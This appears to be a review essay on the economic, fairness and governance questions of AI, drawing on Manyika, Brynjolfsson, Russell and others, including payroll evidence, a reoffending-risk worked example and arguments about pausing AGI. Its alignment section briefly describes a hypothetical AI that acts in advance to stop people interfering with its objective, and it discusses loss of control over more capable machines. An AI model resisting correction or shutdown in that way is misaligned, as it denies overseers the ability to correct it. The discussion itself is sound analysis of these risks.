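Brynjolfsson argues that using AI to automate work is less valuable than using it to extend what people can do. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He wants governments to stop favouring capital over wages, or even favour wages, and to pay for more training. He also wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things that no human can do alone.

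The weak point in Brynjolfsson's argument is that automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart. He concedes this, and Spence calls them "flip sides of the same coin". If software lets one accountant do the work of five, it augments her, but four colleagues may lose their jobs. If the price of accounting then falls and clients want five times as much of it, all five stay employed. The pilots did well because people wanted to fly more, which aircraft designers didn't control. Brynjolfsson's proposal for broad tax incentives is therefore easier to defend than one that asked officials to pick out the technologies that augment people.

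Tyson and Zysman (2022), in *Automation, AI & Work*, emphasise institutions more than the design of the technology. Automation can displace people immediately, but it may take decades for higher productivity to raise demand for other work and for new tasks to appear. They expect rich countries to have enough jobs but too few good ones, meaning jobs with middle-class pay, legal protection and a chance of promotion. They compare Germany with the United States. Both faced the same technology and globalisation, but Germany had broad collective bargaining, works councils and strong training, and its workers fared much better. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these policies, but it is evidence against the idea that technology alone sets wages.

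Tyson and Zysman recommend lifelong training, social benefits for gig workers, and higher minimum wages and tax credits for people who remain in low-paid work. Their view of who needs this help is now more dated than the recommendations. In 2022 they judged that AI at the time could do little of the work of business professionals, teachers and artists, and mentioned concern about a future shortage of software engineers.

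### Evidence from payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examines AI's effects using records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The researchers compared workers by age and by their occupations' exposure to generative AI. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13% relative to others. The researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms, so company-wide staff cuts would not have produced this result.

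The gap has since grown. A revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), using data on millions of workers up to June 2026, finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The 19% measures the difference between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had shrunk by about 11%. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job displacement across the economy.

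How employers use AI also seems to matter. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising the 2025 version, reports that entry-level employment fell where AI mostly automates work but grew robustly where it mostly augments work. This is what one would expect from the Turing Trap, but Brynjolfsson both proposed that theory and helped test it, so it would be good to see other researchers reproduce the result with different data. He and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge from formal education more easily than tacit knowledge from experience. If so, tacit knowledge still protected workers in mid-2026, contrary to one of the reasons for thinking this time is different. But beginners need jobs to acquire that knowledge, so fewer entry-level jobs now could mean fewer experienced workers in the next generation.

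David Autor is more doubtful that AI is responsible. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, he says that nobody really knows how many jobs AI has eliminated, because the whole labour market has been slowing and employment growth among young people is down in every sector. Software jobs peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The general slowdown among young people can't explain the payroll result, since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare young people with other young people. The timing of the fall in software jobs is a better objection. Software companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic, or suffered more than others when interest rates rose. But these explanations get weaker as the gap keeps widening in 2026.

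In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official employment records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker, and an average over all workers can hide a change in who gets hired.

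Later data could show who is right, especially data on what the young people of 2026 earn at thirty-five. If Manyika is right, young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI should find work in other occupations within a few years, even if some of them earn less, and total employment should hold up. If AI breaks with the past, the gap should spread to experienced workers, and AI should take over new occupations soon after they appear. If the outcome depends on how people direct AI, equally exposed occupations should keep diverging according to how employers use it, and countries with different taxes and unions should get different results from the same models. So far, total employment supports Manyika's view, while the difference between jobs that AI automates and jobs that it augments supports Brynjolfsson's.

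### Who gets the gains

People who lose routine jobs often can't afford to stay unemployed while they retrain, so they take worse-paid work. Spence argues that the damage therefore shows up more in the distribution of income than in unemployment. Retraining can repair some of it by making scarce skills more common and leaving fewer people to compete for low-paid work. But retraining takes time and money, which people on lower incomes have less of, so the inequality that automation causes also makes it harder for them to recover. Spence doesn't know whether new skills will eventually undo the harm, but says the evidence so far suggests they won't.

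Manyika expects middle-income economies to do best. Mobile payments and AI-based lending can reach people who have no credit history or formal identification, and new companies can start with little capital. Poorer countries face a harder problem. Many countries before them grew by exporting clothes and other goods that took a lot of cheap labour to make. As robots improve, wages matter less in deciding where to put a factory, and it isn't clear what could replace this route out of poverty.

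Manyika would have liked the issue to include more on countries that don't lead in AI. He recalls how slowly countries with Covid vaccines shared them with poorer ones. Manyika, who had just joined one of the leading AI organisations, warns that the benefits of AI could go to "a few individuals, organizations, and countries", probably those in the lead, unless people deliberately prevent it.

### Biased data and unequal treatment

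AI can also treat people unequally when it makes or informs decisions about them. *Gender Shades* (2018), a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that Manyika cites, tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Better training data can reduce this sort of bias. Gebru and colleagues later proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining who collected it, how, and what it is suitable for.

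Other biases are harder to remove because people disagree about what would count as fair. Manyika's endnotes also cite ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation of software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's maker replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

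Both sides can be right. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second go on to reoffend. A tool labels some people in each group high risk. In both groups, 60% of those labeled high risk reoffend, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Group with 50 reoffenders | Group with 20 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 80 | 20 |
| High risk, but did not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
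| All who did not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 64% | 10% |

The label means the same thing in both groups, yet a person who will not reoffend is over six times as likely to get it in the group with more reoffenders. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool's labels can't have both the same meaning and the same error rates in each group unless the tool predicts perfectly. The recorded rates of reoffending may also be biased, since courts only know about crimes that the police detect. Manyika hopes that having to write fairness into code will make society examine what it means by the word, as happened in this case.

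Sonia Katyal, a law professor who contributed to the issue, argues that people affected by an AI system who have no representation or part in how it works have the same grounds for distrust as people shut out of politics. Her examples include facial recognition, policing and sentencing. American courts have sometimes stepped in when legislatures ignored the interests of minorities, and Katyal wants courts to examine AI decisions in a similar way.

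In *Signs Taken for Wonders*, Michele Elam (2022) argues that AI, like earlier technologies that transformed society, relies on narrow models of the "human" with racialised measures of achievement, expression and progress built into them. Manyika adds that this can exclude other ways of knowing and progressing, including those of Black, Latinx and Indigenous communities. Elam's criticism would apply even to a system that was equally accurate for every group. For instance, a program that grades essays could apply one standard of good English consistently to every student, and Elam would still ask who chose the standard. Collecting more data would not answer that question, which is one reason she wants the arts and humanities to play a much larger part in AI.

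## Whether AI is worth pursuing, and on what conditions

Near the end of his essay, Manyika asks, "Is all this worth it?" If it isn't, he writes, the logical response might be to stop developing and using AI. He thinks this "hardly seems realistic", because companies and countries are competing fiercely, the economic and strategic stakes are huge, and people already find AI useful. He also expects AI to benefit society greatly. So he answers yes, provided people get a list of hard issues right.

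### The 2050 thought experiment

Manyika arrives at the list through a thought experiment, a version of which Stuart Russell once put to a conference panel that included Manyika. Manyika has forgotten the exact wording, but he now puts it like this: it is 2050, AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and people generally agree that it has. What happened?

Starting from success makes people think about more than dangers. They have to explain how people dealt with deepfakes, rather than just name them as a risk, and also who paid for the medical research and how the gains reached poor countries. But because the thought experiment assumes success, it can't show how likely success is. The answer to "What happened?" could also include a halt. For example, governments might have stopped the largest AI projects in 2030 and let them resume in 2040, once researchers knew how to control the results.

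Manyika sorts his own answers into four groups. AI has to be powerful enough to bring the benefits, but also safe and worthy of public trust. People have to use it where it can help most, such as health, climate and basic science, and everyone has to gain. Companies and governments have to develop and govern it responsibly despite the race between them. And society has to adapt its institutions and work out how to be human alongside increasingly powerful machines.

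In an endnote, Manyika points readers to a longer list, *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, without mentioning that he compiled it. *Working List*, last updated in June 2023, divides the four groups into ten problems. It belongs to AI2050, a philanthropic programme that supports researchers working on these problems. He and Eric Schmidt conceived the programme and co-chair it. In 2024 he cut the ten problems to five in "Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment", the closing essay of Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy.

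| Group in the 2022 essay | AI2050 list | 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, safe and trusted AI | Missing abilities; harmful shortcomings; control and alignment | Capable and trustworthy AI; alignment as a separate problem |
| Use where it helps most, with benefits for all | Humanity's greatest challenges; economic effects; access and participation | One problem |
| Responsible development and governance | Responsible use in different settings; misuse and rivalry | One problem |
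| Institutions and being human | Adapting institutions; meaning and purpose | One problem |

The main change is that Manyika now treats alignment as a separate problem rather than as part of the general demand for safe AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the 2024 essay, Manyika wants "pre-agreed protocols for the emergence of superintelligent capabilities", meaning abilities far beyond those of humans.

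He also added markers of progress. Researchers could check some of them, such as whether AI helps more workers than it displaces, or whether training and running it takes far fewer resources. Others are vague, such as "material progress" on inequality, which almost any government could claim. One marker, a celebrated new genre of AI-enabled art with its own "museum-like institutions", would be nice to have, but AI could be hugely beneficial without it. None of the markers that Wladawsky-Berger lists has a number or a date.

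All versions of the list mix goals with safeguards. The first of the ten AI2050 problems, for example, is to overcome the technical limits that stand in the way of more powerful AI, including AGI. A world that used modest AI safely and shared the benefits fairly would fail this condition, because the condition is a reason to pursue AI rather than a test of whether doing so is safe.

### Aligning AI with what?

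Russell thinks AI researchers have been using the wrong definition of intelligence. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for Go, where everyone knows what counts as winning. In the real world, people nearly always leave something out of the objective. Russell compares this to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. A more capable machine can do more damage by pursuing an incomplete objective, and it may even act in advance to stop anyone from interfering.

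He proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are. He describes this as an "assistance game" between a human and a robot. Only the human knows what she wants, and the robot's job is to get it for her. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them based on what she says and does.

One result is that the robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would like it to clear out the garage, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which is worth −10. It can go ahead, or it can ask first and let her stop it:

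Go ahead: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Ask first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is better because the robot might be wrong. If it were certain that its owner would like the idea, it would gain nothing by asking. The advantage also shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is no better than going ahead.

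Russell acknowledges such difficulties. Someone who loses at chess did not want to lose, so a machine that learns from behaviour has to understand how people make mistakes. People's preferences also change. A machine has to serve either the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and it might nudge her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. When several people want different things, the machine needs a way to weigh their preferences against each other.

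Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that preferences are the wrong standard. If ethics means satisfying as many preferences as possible, a large enough crowd of bloodthirsty Romans could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions. Preferences can also be prejudiced, ill informed, or adapted to oppression. A woman who has been poor all her life may have learned not to want much, so a machine that acted on perfect information about her preferences would give her little.

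Tasioulas also cares about how decisions are made. A cancer patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, and it may not matter whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But a defendant has reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because a human judge is a fellow citizen who can answer for the sentence.

Tasioulas is right that learning what people want doesn't settle what they ought to get. But his objection weakens the off-switch argument less, since a machine unsure what is right has the same reason to defer as one unsure what people prefer. Russell's essay also lists the preferences of evil people as an open problem. Tasioulas's claim that some values have no common measure is a more serious difficulty for Russell. Teaching may suit a person better than surgery, but there may be no single profession that is best for her. If he is right, the machine has no single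 scale of value to learn, though the simplest assistance game assumes one.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) applies the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to AI. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Gabriel argues that these principles apply to AI when it helps run the institutions that shape people's lives, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. Whoever uses AI there must justify it to the public, and a private goal such as profit isn't enough. The system must respect basic liberties, which may now include privacy. It should also help give people of similar ability similar prospects, whatever their race, sex or class, and leave the worst-off as well off as possible.

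That last requirement is demanding. Suppose a government can choose between two systems for allocating benefits. One raises average income by $500 a year but the income of the poorest by only $10. The other raises the average by $300 and the income of the poorest by $50. Gabriel's standard favours the second. A system that made the poorest people worse off would fail, however efficient it was. This standard separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones more clearly than any that Manyika offers, though it applies to particular systems and not to AI as a whole. Gabriel also rejects the view that companies can build whatever they like and leave governments to compensate the losers, because a fairer design may protect people's self-respect in ways that a later payment can't.

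### Rivals and regulators

Competition, most obviously between armed forces, makes responsible development harder. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, worries that an AI-run cyberattack could come too fast for its victim to assess. A government might therefore let its own systems strike back automatically, or even strike first. Schmidt wants rivals to explore limits on destructive, destabilising or unpredictable uses of AI, ideally through some form of arms control. If that is too ambitious, they can begin with confidence-building measures. The United States, China and Russia could tell each other in general terms what they are doing, and nuclear powers could publicly commit to letting only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

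Schmidt admits that verification would be harder than it is for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count warheads, but anyone who has a trained AI system can easily copy it and run it on fairly small machines. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. That distinction may be no easier to police, since a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can probably plan them for an army.

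Limits on building new systems may be more practical. Schmidt notes that creating a sophisticated AI takes a lot of computing power, although copying and running it generally doesn't. Large computing centres are easier to find than copied files. Getting countries to agree may be the harder problem. Schmidt also wants the United States to preserve its lead, and a country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there.

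Ash Carter, the former defence secretary, denies that ethical values put a country at a disadvantage. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, whom Manyika cites, warn that competition can get in the way of safety. Both claims can be true. Careful engineering often makes a system more useful, since an army gains nothing from a weapon that fires at the wrong target. But suppose two companies are about to release similar products, and each could test for six more months. Both might prefer that they both test, but if only one does, the other may take its customers, so each has a reason to skip the tests. Carter's argument is about a country's position over many years, while the companies have to decide this month. An agreement or law binding both companies would remove the problem.

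Manyika's contributors on law and government show how hard it may be to write such laws. Manyika says the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the law professor Martha Minow stress the lack of "ground truth", a reliable record of the right answer. A bank, for example, can't see whether the people it turned away would have repaid their loans. Dwork and Minow also discuss what happens when usefulness and profit conflict with privacy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Aziz Huq consider how to achieve what they call artificially intelligent regulation.

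Governments also want to use AI themselves. Diane Coyle writes about the history of "seeing rooms", from which officials hope to observe and optimise everything, and finds them dangerous even when the intentions are good. Helen Margetts wants governments to be ambitious with AI but points out that their decisions involve more moral judgment than those of firms. A delivery company can send its vans wherever they save the most fuel, but data alone can't settle whether a city should give a flat to a family with a sick child before someone who has waited ten years.

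Manyika also complains that commercial uses of AI get too much money, but he gives no figures. Some money does go to other work, such as the $10 million that Schmidt Sciences, the organisation behind AI2050, awarded for AI safety research in February 2025. Totals would be hard to compare because commercial and public benefits overlap. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is one of Manyika's best examples of AI helping science, came from a company. His complaint is most convincing for work that no customer will pay for, such as finding ways to verify a treaty.

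### When would yes become no?

A halt would be hard to bring about, but that doesn't show it would be a bad idea, any more than the difficulty of ending all wars is an argument for war.

Governments also have options between stopping all AI development and carrying on as before. They could ban certain uses, limit the power of new systems, or allow narrow AI and hold off on AGI. Holding off on AGI looks attractive given Manyika's own claim that the potential gains from narrow AI alone are large enough to guarantee intense competition. Society could keep tools like AlphaFold without building general AI. Russell would reply that the benefits of general AI are far greater. It is also harder to separate narrow from general AI than it was in 2022, now that companies sell the same general models for writing code, answering questions and doing research.

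Manyika doesn't specify which conditions, if unmet, would make AI not worth pursuing, or who would decide. Some of them couldn't be tested in advance anyway, since nobody can know whether AI has benefited everyone until long after people have adopted it.

Manyika comes closest to setting a threshold in the AI2050 list, where "solve" can mean making enough progress to "stay significantly ahead of the challenges" as AI advances. In October 2026 he proposed a similar principle, that capability should not advance faster than risk management. Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2022 essay, because developers would have to slow down or stop whenever their safeguards fell behind.

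In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Manyika could agree with every condition and still disagree with the signatories about what to do in the meantime. They want developers to wait, while he wants development to continue as people work on the problems. He also wants that work to start quickly. In a 2024 commentary for Fortune, he wrote that the year would set the course of AI's effects on society for decades.

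The best argument for waiting is that a society that waits too long can still go ahead later, but one that loses control of machines more capable than itself may not get a second chance. Russell's essay supports this argument more than his resignation about AI's "unstoppable" momentum would suggest. He thinks the standard model, which developers used for almost all the AI systems of 2022, makes a loss of control "almost inevitable", and he doesn't claim to have finished the alternative.

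But waiting has a cost, and Russell's economic figures allow a rough estimate of it. At his discount rate of 5%, delaying all of AGI's benefits by one year reduces their present value by about 5%. A delay of ten years reduces it by 39%:

1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 0.05

1 − 1/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

Considering only these benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes a 5% risk of losing them all. A ten-year delay would have to remove a risk of nearly 40%. This calculation leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill, which could make even a long delay worthwhile, and the people who would die during the delay for lack of better medicine. Still, it suggests that short pauses with a definite purpose are easier to justify than long ones. Whether to delay also depends heavily on how large the risk is, which Manyika's essay does not estimate.

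Manyika's best reply is that a pause by some developers wouldn't stop the others, and might put the least careful ones ahead. Russell's doubts about enforcement support this reply. Governments have failed to stop malware, and a ban on dangerous AI would have to work much better than that. But Manyika's conditions face the same difficulty, because a reckless developer who can defeat a pause can also ignore every standard of responsible development. Manyika could add that capable AI may help fix the faults of current systems, so a pause might slow safety work as well. This is a good argument for exempting safety research from a pause, but a weaker one for releasing new products.

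Companies or governments could also agree on a series of limits on AI capabilities, and let developers pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would create points at which the answer could be no, which Manyika's conditional yes lacks. His 2024 essay goes some way towards this. One of the markers Wladawsky-Berger lists is testing for likely new capabilities before anyone achieves them.

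For such a plan to work, companies need a way to measure capability. They can easily measure how well a model predicts text, but that would miss a good deal of capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, and extra memory or tools can make a system more capable without changing the model.

A better limit would depend on what a complete system can do with its memory and tools, and companies would have to retest the system whenever they changed any part of it. Someone other than the companies should probably run the tests, since every company would want its own system to pass.
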